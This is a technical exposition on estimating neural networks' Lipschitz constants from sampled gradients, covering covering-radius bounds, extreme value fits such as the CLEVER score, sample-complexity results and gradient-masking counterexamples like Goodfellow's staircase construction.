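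In the example, the gap multiplied by $n^{2/d}$ approaches a Weibull distribution, a standard distribution for extremes of bounded quantities. In *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements*, Zhou and Spall (2026) prove an exact Weibull limit of this type for high-dimensional random search, even when every measurement is noisy. The next section covers extrapolation beyond the largest observed value, which relies on such limits.

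These results apply only when $n$ is large, however, and in high dimension no practical test set is large enough. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) found that when $n$ is far below $2^d$, random search converges much more slowly than the classical asymptotic estimates predict. For $d=100$, $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$. The formula $L-a\|x-x^*\|^2$ usually holds only near the peak, and with so few points, none may land close enough for it to apply.

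### Steep regions in piecewise linear networks

A ReLU network has no smooth peak in its gradient norm, because the gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries. As on the unit square, the estimate is then either exactly right or wrong by some fixed amount. If the steepest pieces together hold a share $p$ of the data distribution, $n$ independent points all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 10,000 test points:

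| Share $p$ of inputs in the steep region | Probability that every test point misses it | Points needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | about 3,000,000 |

Input dimension affects the estimate only through $p$, and its effect depends on the shape of the steep region. Suppose inputs are uniform on a unit cube and the steep region is a smaller cube that spans 90% of the range of every input. In two dimensions, the steep region holds 81% of the inputs. In 100 dimensions, it holds $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, and 10,000 test points all miss it with probability 0.77. But a region on one side of a flat boundary, like the boundary a single ReLU creates, can hold half of all inputs in any dimension. A steep region that exists only where many ReLUs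 are in one particular combination of states may hold only a tiny share.

Ten thousand test points also cover at most 10,000 linear pieces. If a network has many more pieces than that within the data region, the test-set maximum does not cover most of them, and only the quantile guarantee limits their total share.

### What a valid upper bound requires

Turning the lower bound into an upper bound takes extra information about how the gradient behaves between test points. Suppose a number $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change, so that

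$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|\le M\|x-y\|$$

for all $x$ and $y$ in the domain, with the dual norm on the left. Let $\rho$ be the covering radius of the test points, which is the largest distance from any input in the domain to its nearest test point. Every input $x$ then has a test point $x_i$ within $\rho$, and $\|\nabla f(x)\|\le\|\nabla f(x_i)\|+M\rho$. Taking the supremum over a convex domain gives

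$$\max_i\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\;\le\;L\;\le\;\max_i\|\nabla f(x_i)\|+M\rho.$$

This works well on the unit square. A regular grid of 10,000 points, each at the centre of a square of side 0.01, has a covering radius of about 0.007, so with $M=5$ the two sides of the inequality differ by only 0.035. Random points cover the square less evenly. For 10,000 points drawn uniformly at random, a bound from Malherbe and Vayatis gives a covering radius of at most 0.052, with 95% confidence.

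The bound is useless for colour images in CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 input values. Balls of radius $\rho$ around the test points must cover the cube of possible images, so their total volume must be at least 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of volume 1 has a radius of about 13.4. Even with a perfect arrangement of 10,000 points, the covering radius is about 13.4 or more, while a single point at the centre of the cube gives 27.7. A covering radius of 0.1 would take more than $10^{6500}$ points. As Malherbe and Vayatis note, the covering radius can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the term $M\rho$ takes about $2^d$ times as many points.

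Placing points where they matter most saves some of this work, because a region whose gradient norm is far below the maximum needs only sparse coverage. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied how many evaluations it takes to find a Lipschitz function's maximum and certify it to within $\varepsilon$. They showed that the number is nearly proportional to

$$\int\frac{dx}{\big(\max g-g(x)+\varepsilon\big)^{d}},$$

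where $g$ is the function to maximise. With the gradient norm as $g$ and $M$ as its known Lipschitz constant, the same result applies here. The integrand is largest where the gradient norm is close to its maximum, so an efficient search concentrates its points there. The dimension is still in the exponent.

The number $M$ is itself hard to obtain. For a ReLU network there is usually no finite $M$, because the gradient jumps. For networks with differentiable activations, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the smallest valid $M$ the curvature constant and compute a proven upper bound on it layer by layer. In the Euclidean norm, if one function $g$ feeds into another function $h$, with Lipschitz constants $L_g$ and $L_h$ and curvature constants $M_g$ and $M_h$, the curvature constant of the combination is at most

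$$L_h M_g+M_h L_g^2.$$

This calculation needs proven Lipschitz bounds for the layers, which already give a proven bound on $L$ without any test points. The covering bound is useful only if it is smaller than that one.

A bound on the gradient's change is more useful around a single input, where nothing has to be covered. If the predicted class leads a rival by $g$ at $x$, and this logit difference has gradient norm $G$ there and curvature constant $M$, the formula from Entesari and colleagues certifies the prediction against that rival up to the radius

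$$\frac{-G+\sqrt{G^2+2Mg}}{M}.$$

With $g=2$, $G=8$ and $M=10$, the radius is 0.22. Dividing the difference by the gradient norm alone would give 0.25, which is not a valid certificate.

### What low intrinsic dimension changes

Images occupy only part of the cube of possible pixel values. If data lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, that intrinsic dimension replaces $d$ in the rates above. One way to define it is the doubling dimension $k=\log_2 D$, where $D$ is the smallest number such that $D$ balls of half the radius can always cover a ball in the data region. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, recall that a region of diameter $\Delta$ then needs at most $(2\Delta/t)^k$ balls of radius $t$ to cover it.

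For a covering radius of one tenth of the diameter, this comes to $20^k$ well-placed points, which is 400 for $k=2$, 8,000 for $k=3$ and about $10^{13}$ for $k=10$. By this bound, 10,000 points are enough only if the data are at most about three-dimensional. The gap at a smooth peak is less severe, since the factor $n^{-2/k}$ is 0.16 for $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, as in the table above.

Adversarial perturbations push inputs off the surface, but the covering bound extends to these inputs if $M$ also holds there. An input within $\varepsilon$ of the data is within $\varepsilon+\rho$ of some test point, so its gradient norm is at most the test-set maximum plus $M(\rho+\varepsilon)$. The $n^{-2/k}$ law does not extend to them, because the test-set maximum converges to the largest gradient norm on the surface as test points are added. If a nearby input off the surface has a larger gradient norm,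 part of the gap remains however large the test set is.

### Theorems about function values

Most work on estimating Lipschitz constants from samples assumes that the estimator can observe the function's values but not its gradients. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) derives the number of samples any such method needs. The theorems and proofs are in the third chapter of Huang's doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (2023).

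The domain is a cube of side $a$, and no second partial derivative of the function exceeds $K$ in size. The method may choose its inputs freely and receives exact function values. If its error is below $\varepsilon$ for every function of this kind, then

$$n\ge\left(\frac{C\,aK}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

For the Euclidean norm, Huang states $C=1/20$. The proof places balls of radius $20\varepsilon/K$ in small cubes of about that side length, but a ball of that radius needs a cube twice as wide. The argument therefore supports a constant of about $1/40$, with the same exponent. With this smaller constant, $a=K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound still requires about 9,500 function values in ten dimensions and $6\times10^{39}$ in 100.

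The proof compares a function that is zero everywhere with one that is zero except for a smooth bump inside one small ball. The bump's maximum gradient norm is $2\varepsilon$. If the cube has room for more separate balls than the method has queries, at least one ball contains no query. A bump in that ball leaves every observed value at zero, so the method returns the same estimate for both functions. Their true Lipschitz constants are 0 and $2\varepsilon$, so the estimate must be wrong by at least $\varepsilon$ for one of them.

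The lower bound also applies to methods that observe gradients at the same inputs, including the test-set maximum. The bump's value and gradient are both zero outside its ball, so these methods can't detect it either. The bound does not apply to methods that read the network's weights, because these use information about the function between the sampled inputs.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a method that reaches this rate. It divides the cube into small cells, fits a plane to the function values in each cell by least squares, and returns the largest slope. Without noise, the number of samples it needs matches the lower bound up to factors that depend on the dimension. Its error therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. This is slower than the $n^{-2/d}$ rate at a smooth peak because the theorem allows a new worst-case function for every $n$, with a bump just small enough for $n$ queries to miss,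 while the faster rate applies to one fixed function as $n$ grows.

If $K$ is known, adding the method's maximum error, a multiple of $aK/n^{1/d}$, to its estimate gives a valid upper bound that converges to the true constant. This is the same as the covering bound, but obtained from function values. With Gaussian noise, the required number of samples grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{-d}$, but a trained model's outputs have no noise. The thesis's experiments use at most three inputs, partly because the rival method, which computes slopes between all pairs of points, was already slow. It took about 4,000 seconds to reach an accuracy that the least-squares method reached in 8.5 seconds.

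Malherbe and Vayatis proved that, for any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ on the unit cube, the slope between two uniformly drawn points exceeds $tL$ with probability at most $5e^{-cdt^2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $c$ is an absolute constant. The number of evaluations needed for a good estimate therefore grows exponentially with the dimension for any such function. Steep slopes are rare because two random points in a high-dimensional cube lie far apart, while the values of a Lipschitz function at them tend to be similar.

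Gradients avoid this problem. For a linear function with a weight vector of length 1, one gradient gives the exact Lipschitz constant, which is 1, in any dimension. The slope between two random points in 100 dimensions is typically about 0.1, because the line between them is almost perpendicular to the weight vector.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, analysed the same kind of slope for twice continuously differentiable functions. With $n$ uniform samples, the probability that no pair gives a slope of at least $(1-\eta)L-C_0\eta$ is at most

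$$3\exp\!\big(-n\kappa\,\eta^{2d-1}\big),$$

where $C_0$ and $\kappa$ do not depend on $n$ or $\eta$. A good slope requires two points near the steepest input, on opposite sides of it and lined up with its gradient. The proof puts two thin cones there and asks for a sample in each. By this bound, halving $\eta$ takes $2^{2d-1}$ times as many samples, which is about 524,000 times in ten dimensions. A gradient-based estimate needs only one nearby point, on any side, and 32 times as many samples to halve its gap at a smooth peak. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their own estimator, which extrapolates from the distribution of slopes, on five functions of one variable.

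The most recent of these results, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, applies to noisy function values. It constructs its lower confidence bound by testing candidate constants and rejecting a candidate if every function with that constant or a smaller one fits the observations too poorly. The bound is the smallest candidate not rejected. As the number of sampled inputs grows, the test eventually rejects every value below the true constant. Without noise, the bound is the largest slope between any two sampled points. The paper proves convergence but gives no rate, so it doesn't indicate how many inputs are enough.

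### Comparing test sets of different sizes

Two test-set maxima are comparable only if they come from the same number of points. Suppose gradient norms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The largest of 10,000 values is then 9.8 on average and the largest of 50,000 is 11.4, so the same model looks 16% steeper on the larger set. Khromov and Singh used four times as many samples for ResNet50 as for the vision transformer, so a direct comparison of those two maxima would be biased in the transformer's favour.

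One fair way to compare test sets of different sizes is to draw many random subsets of the smaller size from the larger set and average their maxima. Another is to compare a fixed quantile, such as the gradient norm that 1% of inputs exceed. A larger sample makes the estimate of this quantile more precise without systematically raising it.

Even among test sets of equal size, the estimate can vary widely because it depends on the single steepest point. If 9,999 test points have gradient norms below 5 and one has a norm of 40, the test-set maximum is 40. This is a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, provided it isn't an artefact of automatic differentiation. But if such steep inputs make up one in 10,000 of the distribution, a second test set of the same size has a 0.37 probability of containing none, in which case the estimate for the same model would be below 5. Ashlagi and colleagues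 raise a similar objection to the Lipschitz constant itself, since a single pair of points can make it arbitrarily large even if the function is almost constant elsewhere. They replace it with an average of local slopes to study how hard a function is to learn. An average is unsuitable for measuring adversarial robustness because it would hide the rare steep inputs that matter.

The ordinary bootstrap does not measure this uncertainty. It draws $n$ points from the test set with replacement, recomputes the maximum, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. A resample contains the steepest test point with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n\approx0.63$, so about 63% of the resampled maxima equal the original one. Another 23% equal the second-largest value, and none is larger than the original. A 95% bootstrap interval therefore ends at the observed maximum, although the true supremum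 is at least that large and usually larger. More resamples don't help, because they add no information about inputs steeper than those in the test set.

### Comparing input dimensions and image resolutions

Changing the image resolution can change the gradient norm even if the classifier's behaviour stays the same. For example, a classifier for small images can be adapted to images with twice as many pixels per side by averaging each $2\times2$ block of pixels first. Each new pixel then has a quarter of the influence of the old one. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, which applies to pixelwise attacks, is unchanged because the four quarters add up to the original value. The $\ell_2$ norm is halved, since $\sqrt{4\times(1/4)^2}=1/2$.

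The classifier is no more robust to a given visible change than before, because lightening a patch of the picture by the same amount now changes four times as many pixels. This doubles the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which cancels the effect of the smaller gradient.

Other models change differently with resolution, depending on how the typical gradient per pixel varies with the number of inputs $d$. Going from CIFAR-10 images, at 32 by 32 pixels, to ImageNet images at 224 by 224 multiplies $d$ by 49:

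| Typical gradient per pixel | Change in $\ell_2$ norm | Change in $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 7 times larger | 49 times larger |
| shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ | unchanged | 7 times larger |
| shrinks as $1/d$, as with averaging | 7 times smaller | unchanged |

A later section takes up the empirical question of which row describes trained networks. In all three rows, the $\ell_1$ norm grows seven times as much as the $\ell_2$ norm, so the choice of norm can change which of two models appears smoother. Multiplying the $\ell_2$ norm by $\sqrt d$ removes the difference. The result is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the root-mean-square change per pixel, a measure of perturbation size that doesn't grow when the same picture has more pixels.

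## Can extreme value theory correct the underestimate?

Extreme value theory can correct much of the underestimate when the gradient norm approaches its maximum smoothly and the inputs have few dimensions. When the inputs have many dimensions, the correction is too uncertain to be useful. The method does not produce a proven upper bound in any dimension.

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in random samples. To apply it, one splits a large sample of gradient norms into batches and keeps the largest norm from each. If these maxima bunch up just below some value, the upper limit of the gradient norm is probably close to that value, but if they thin out gradually, the limit may be much higher. Fitting a distribution to the maxima gives an estimate of the limit.

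### The limit law for maxima

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling for each $n$, this maximum converges to a distribution that is not concentrated on a single value. The limit then belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. Its cumulative distribution function is

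$$G(y)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\gamma-y}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}\right]\quad\text{for } y<\gamma,$$

and 1 from $\gamma$ upwards. The endpoint $\gamma$ is the ceiling, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\beta$ the shape. The method fits all three numbers to the batch maxima and reports the fitted $\gamma$ as the Lipschitz constant.

Weng and colleagues justify the choice of family by noting that a Lipschitz function has bounded gradients. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) makes the same argument for slopes. But the maxima of a bounded quantity can also follow the Gumbel law, for example if the probability of landing within $t$ of the upper bound is $e^{-1/t}$ for small $t$. Some bounded quantities, such as the gradient norm of a ReLU network, have no limit law.

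The assumption holds for a smooth peak in $d$ dimensions. The probability of a gradient norm within $t$ of the ceiling is then proportional to $t^{d/2}$ (see the previous section), which gives a reverse Weibull with shape $\beta=d/2$. If the peak lies on the boundary of the sampled region, the shape is typically $(d+1)/2$, which is almost the same in high dimension.

### Slopes between pairs of points

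G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang introduced the method for use in global optimisation in *Estimation of the Lipschitz Constant of a Function* (1996), working with slopes rather than gradients. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) recommends the method for robots and other controlled systems and describes the steps. One draws $n$ pairs of data points, computes the slope between the points in each pair and keeps the largest. Repeating this $m$ times gives $m$ maxima. The estimate is the endpoint of a reverse Weibull distribution fitted to these maxima.

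*Topics in Lipschitz global optimisation* (Zhang, 1997), a summary of a doctoral thesis supervised by Wood, reports tests on functions of one and of several variables. Higher dimension degrades this version more than one based on gradients, because finding a steep slope takes two well-placed points instead of one. At a smooth peak in $d$ dimensions, the shape parameter is about $(3d-1)/2$, compared with $d/2$ for gradient norms, so it rises from 1 in one dimension, which is easy to fit, to 14.5 in ten.

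### CLEVER, step by step

Weng and colleagues replaced slopes with gradient norms and applied the method to image classifiers. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction for one image to a chosen target class:

1. Take the difference $g$ between the logit of the predicted class and that of the target class.
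2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius $R=5$ around the image.
3. Compute the gradient of $g$ at each point, measure it in the dual norm and keep the largest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 batch maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed values most probable.
6. Divide the value of $g$ at the image by the fitted endpoint. The score is the result or $R$, whichever is smaller.

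An untargeted score is the smallest score over all other classes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an implementation in a widely available software library and explains that the score is capped at $R$ because the estimated constant may not apply outside the ball.

Each score needs 512,000 gradients, in 500 batches of 1,024. On one graphics card of the time, a batch took 5 seconds for ResNet-50, so 500 batches took about 42 minutes per image and target. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score, and advised doubling the number of batches until the score settles. A settled score can still be wrong, because extra batches give a more precise estimate of the distribution of the maximum of 1,024 values but don't test whether 1,024 is large enough for the limit law to apply.

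The sampling has another weakness in high dimensions, because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, a uniform point in a Euclidean ball of radius 5 falls within 4.95 of the centre with probability about $4\times10^{-14}$, so practically every sampled gradient comes from a distance of almost 5. Carlini and Wagner's attack, the strongest Euclidean attack in the CLEVER paper's tests, fooled the CIFAR-10 networks at average distances between about 0.15 and 2.1, where CLEVER takes almost no samples.

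### Goodness of fit and comparisons with attacks

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. They counted a fit as good if the test did not reject it at the 5% level. Between 93.3% and 100% of fits passed, depending on the network, norm and target, and in most settings all of them did.

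The pass rates are suspiciously high. If the maxima followed a reverse Weibull with known parameters, the test would still reject about 5% of fits by chance, or 25 in 500. It rejects fewer here because the parameters come from the same data as the test, which makes the standard threshold too lenient. The test also checks the fit only over the range of the observed maxima. Over that range, a reverse Weibull with a large shape parameter is almost identical to a Gumbel distribution, so maxima from a distribution with no upper limit could pass.

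The main experiments compared CLEVER with attacks on 11 networks. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, while CLEVER estimates a lower bound. The score should therefore be the smaller of the two. These are some of the average Euclidean sizes:

| Network and target class | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER | Wood and Zhang's slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
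| MNIST digits, convolutional network, random class | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network, random class | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, runner-up class | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, random class | 0.647 | 0.299 | not computed |

The slope method clearly fails on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, where it puts the average lower bound at about 2.5, although attacks succeeded at 0.37. The bound is too large because slopes between random points are too small in high dimension, for the reasons given in the previous section.

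CLEVER does much better, but it also fails in some cases. In the third row, its average score is more than twice the average size of the successful attacks, so for at least some images a perturbation smaller than the score changed the prediction. Kinks cannot explain this failure, because the network uses softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU. In the Euclidean norm, the average score exceeds the average attack size in 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target.

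The Euclidean score was larger than the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for at most 4% of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, but for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess was usually small. For pixelwise perturbations, the scores on these three networks never exceeded the perturbations the attacks found, but they were several times smaller. Passing this check is weak evidence of accuracy, since a score of zero would always pass.

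### Batches from the data distribution

CLEVER extrapolates from samples around one image. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, drew batches from the data distribution instead, so their estimate directly extends the test-set maximum. They recorded the largest gradient norm of the loss in each batch and fitted a generalised extreme value distribution, which covers all three families in one formula:

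$$G(y)=\exp\!\left[-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right].$$

A negative $\xi$ gives a reverse Weibull with shape $\beta=-1/\xi$ and ceiling $\mu+\sigma/|\xi|$. If $\xi$ is zero (the Gumbel limit) or positive, there is no ceiling. This form has the advantage that the data can contradict the assumption of a finite ceiling.

They used the fitted distribution to estimate the gradient norm that one batch maximum in 1,000 would exceed ($p=0.001$). With batches of 100 points, about one input in 100,000 would exceed it. Extrapolation can therefore reach rarer inputs than the test set contains, but the estimate is a quantile rather than an endpoint, so it still allows for some inputs with larger gradient norms.

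Their loss was the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It is negative when the classification is correct, so dividing its distance below zero by the fitted constant gives an estimated safe radius:

| Network | Largest gradient norm | Average estimated radius | Average size of best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 122 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
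| CIFAR-10, strongest gradient penalty | 1.33 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 17.5 | 0.036 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, strongest gradient penalty | 2.12 | 0.26 | 1.75 |

The averages keep the right order, but using one constant for all images makes the radius very small for an undefended network. For pixelwise perturbations, the estimate gave no guarantee at any distance. The loss cannot be more than 1 below zero, so an average radius of 0.006 implies a fitted constant of at most about 180 for the undefended CIFAR-10 network. This is no more than 1.5 times the network's largest reported gradient norm, so the extrapolation itself was modest.

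Finlay and Oberman called their bounds heuristic. They applied the same kind of fit to the error of a linear approximation to the loss, then combined the result with each image's gradient. For one CIFAR-10 network, this gave an upper bound of 19.4% on the error rate under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, but attacks raised the error rate to 24.9%. They attributed failures on some images to the difficulty of estimating the approximation error accurately.

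### How precisely can a fit locate the ceiling?

The example from the previous section shows the effect of increasing the dimension $d$. Points are uniform in a ball of radius 1, and the gradient norm at distance $r$ from the centre is $10(1-r^2)$, so its true maximum is 10. The largest gradient norm in a batch of $n$ points follows, almost exactly, a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint 10, shape $d/2$ and scale $10\,n^{-2/d}$. This is an ideal case for the method, which assumes a reverse Weibull distribution.

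The table uses CLEVER's setting of 500 batches of 1,024 samples each. The intervals come from the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood and describe a typical fit of the generalised extreme value distribution.

| Dimension $d$ | Average of the largest of all 512,000 values | Typical 95% interval for the ceiling (true value 10) | Probability that the fit has no finite ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
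| 10 | 9.3 | 9.5 to 10.8 | negligible |
| 20 | 7.4 | 8 to 16 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.2 | 5.6 to infinity | 9% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.5 to infinity | 26% |

Extrapolation removes most of the error in ten dimensions, but in 100 dimensions the fit can hardly distinguish a ceiling of 4 from no ceiling at all. The ceiling is $\mu+\sigma/|\xi|$, and the true $\xi$ is $-2/d$. With 500 batches, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.03 in every row. In ten dimensions $\xi$ is $-0.2$, which is clearly negative, but in 100 dimensions it is $-0.02$, which is smaller in magnitude than the standard error. Dividing by an estimate that close to zero can give almost any ceiling. For a smooth peak in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, $\xi$ would be about $-0.0007$.

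Restricting the fit to the reverse Weibull family, as CLEVER does, hides this problem. When $\xi\ge0$ fits the data best, the likelihood keeps rising as the endpoint moves towards infinity, so the reported estimate depends on where the software stops searching.

More batches help in this ideal case. In 100 dimensions, about 350,000 batches (350 million gradients) would narrow the 95% interval to roughly 9 to 11, and plain random search would need far more gradients for the same accuracy. But this works only because the formula $10(1-r^2)$ holds throughout the ball. With 500 batches, the maxima lie between about 1 and 2.4, and the fit has to extrapolate from these to 10. A function whose gradient norms levelled off at 2.5 could produce the same batches and the same fit.

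These figures also show why intrinsic dimension matters. If the data lie near a ten-dimensional surface, the maxima of batches drawn from the data have a shape parameter of about 5, and the fit may give a useful estimate of the largest gradient norm on that surface. CLEVER loses this advantage because it samples the full ball around an image, where every pixel varies.

### ReLU networks and rare steep regions

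In a ReLU network the gradient norm has no smooth peak. Weng and colleagues proved that for one hidden layer of $U$ ReLUs and $d$ inputs, it takes at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{U}{i}$$

different values, because the ReLUs' boundaries cut the input space into at most that many regions. Three ReLUs on a plane, for instance, give at most seven. The gradient norm then has a positive probability of equalling its ceiling exactly. As the batch size grows, the probability that a batch maximum equals the ceiling tends to 1, so the maxima converge to a single value and no rescaling gives any of the three families. The result comes from the appendix of the paper that introduced CLEVER, and it contradicts the assumption behind the fit.

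On the unit square used earlier, the maximum of a batch of 20 points is 1 with probability 0.43 and 5.66 otherwise, which no smooth distribution resembles. With 1,024 points per batch, virtually every batch maximum is 5.66, so the plain maximum is already exact and extrapolation is unnecessary.

A large network has so many linear pieces that its observed gradient norms may look continuous, which would explain why the fits pass their tests. The approximation can still fail at the top of the range, where a few small pieces may be much steeper than the rest. If the steepest pieces fill one ten-millionth of the ball, all 512,000 of CLEVER's points miss them with probability 0.95. The batch maxima then come only from the other pieces, and the fitted endpoint can be far too low, however well the curve fits. The next section describes a counterexample to CLEVER that Ian Goodfellow built from misleading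 gradients, and the CLEVER team's reply.

### An estimate of a bound

Even when the limit law holds exactly, the fitted endpoint is the centre of a range of plausible values. In the ten-dimensional example, about half of all fits give an endpoint below 10, which makes the safe radius too large.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, tried to allow for this when planning the movements of a simulated quadrotor and a robot arm. They fitted maximum slopes, checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and then used

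$$\hat L=\hat\gamma+\Phi^{-1}(\rho)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the fitted endpoint $\hat\gamma$ and $\Phi^{-1}(\rho)$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. For $\rho=0.975$, this adds 1.96 standard errors. The aim is for $\hat L$ to exceed the true constant with probability $\rho$. Their safety guarantee relies on three such constants, so they state it with probability $\rho^3$, or 0.93. As Knuth and colleagues acknowledge, the probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. It covers random variation in the fit, but not a wrong distribution or a steep region that the sample missed.

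Multiplying a sampled estimate by a safety factor does not reliably correct the underestimate either. *On Using Estimates of Lipschitz Constants in Global Optimization* (1990) studied algorithms that multiply the largest slope between successive evaluation points by a fixed factor. It gives examples of one-variable functions for which such an algorithm misses the global optimum, however large the factor. Chakrabarty and colleagues rejected safety factors as unreliable and instead estimated the upper end of the slope distribution with a smoothed histogram. Their method avoids assuming a reverse Weibull distribution but still depends on the sampled slopes.

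*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) independently tested CLEVER against a method that computes an interval containing the true local constant, even with rounding errors. CLEVER's estimates were almost always slightly too low, with an average relative error of about $-1\%$. But for a ReLU network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER returned about 127 at one point in training and less than 4 at every other point. The interval method showed that 127 was wrong. An unstable endpoint fit could produce such a value, but CLEVER's output alone could not have ruled out that the network had briefly become steep.

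Later papers do not always distinguish estimates from bounds. *LipBaB* (2021), which computes exact constants for ReLU networks, correctly lists CLEVER as a heuristic. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) cites CLEVER as an example of work on "tighter upper bounds", although it also calls the method an estimate. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) instead computes proven upper bounds on local constants from the network's weights, so a steep region that no sample reached cannot make them too low. It finds that these bounds broadly agree with the failure rate under attack at the same radius for a conventionally trained network and one trained with a penalty on its Jacobian.

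## What do gradients at the test points fail to show?

The gradient at a test point measures how fast the output changes immediately around that point. An attacker moves the input a finite distance, over which the function may behave quite differently. The largest gradient norm over the test set can therefore be zero even when small perturbations easily fool the classifier. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where a model's gradients are uninformative but small perturbations still change its output.

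### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple construction. Take an ordinary undefended network $g$ and pass its input through a staircase first:

$$f(x)=g(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

The function $h$ rounds each pixel up to the next multiple of $1/c$. With $c=255$, no pixel changes by more than $1/255$, so $f$ behaves much like $g$ and is about as easy to fool. But $h$ is flat between its jumps, so the gradient of $f$ is zero at almost every input. CLEVER extrapolates from gradients at random points around an image. Those gradients would all be zero, so CLEVER would give the same result as for a constant function.

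CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz functions, which cannot have jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a straight ramp covering a fraction $\delta$ of the step. The ramp rises by $1/c$ over a width of $\delta/c$, so its slope is $1/\delta$, and the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is $1/\delta$ times that of $g$. A random pixel value lands on a ramp with probability $\delta$. For example, let $g(x)=10x$ with a single input. With $\delta=0.2$, $f$ has slope 50 on a fifth of the interval and slope 0 elsewhere. With $\delta=0.001$, it has slope 10,000 on a thousandth of the interval. In both cases, moving the input by $8/255$ changes the output by 0.31, the same as for $g$, because the move crosses eight whole steps.

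An image's gradient is sure to vanish only if all its pixel values lie on flat parts. Ten thousand random images of CIFAR-10 size contain about 31 million pixel values, so for every gradient to vanish with 97% probability, $\delta$ must be about $10^{-9}$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is then a billion times that of $g$, although $f$ is hardly easier to fool than $g$. Neither the test-set maximum nor the true constant describes what an attack of ordinary size can do to $f$.

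### Eight-bit images

Real test images make the problem worse, because their pixel values are not random. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on the scale from 0 to 1 every value is a multiple of $1/255$. Suppose a classifier starts by rounding each pixel to the nearest such multiple:

$$h\!\left(\tfrac{k}{255}+t\right)=\tfrac{k}{255}\quad\text{for } |t|<\tfrac{1}{510}.$$

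If a classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest 8-bit value, every test image sits at the centre of a small cube on which the classifier is constant. The gradient there is zero, so the maximum over the test set is zero however many images it contains. Rounding leaves the test images unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy on them is unchanged too. A perturbation of $8/255$ is exactly eight rounding steps, so it produces another 8-bit image, which rounding also leaves unchanged. Any adversarial image built from whole steps that fools the original classifier therefore also fools the rounded one.

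The flat part of each step can be tiny. If ramps replace the jumps and fill 99% of each step, leaving a flat strip of 0.5% on either side of each multiple, the function is Lipschitz with a constant only about 1% larger than the original classifier's. Its gradient is still zero at every 8-bit image. Goodfellow's ramps have to be narrow for random samples to miss them, but a maximum over unmodified test images misses ramps of any width.

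A zero gradient does reflect some robustness here. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) points out that rounding removes any pixelwise perturbation smaller than half a step. In its tests on binary inputs, where half a step is 0.5, rounded models kept full accuracy under attacks of size up to 0.3 but lost much of it at 0.5. For 8-bit images, half a step is about 0.002, a sixteenth of the usual attack size of $8/255$.

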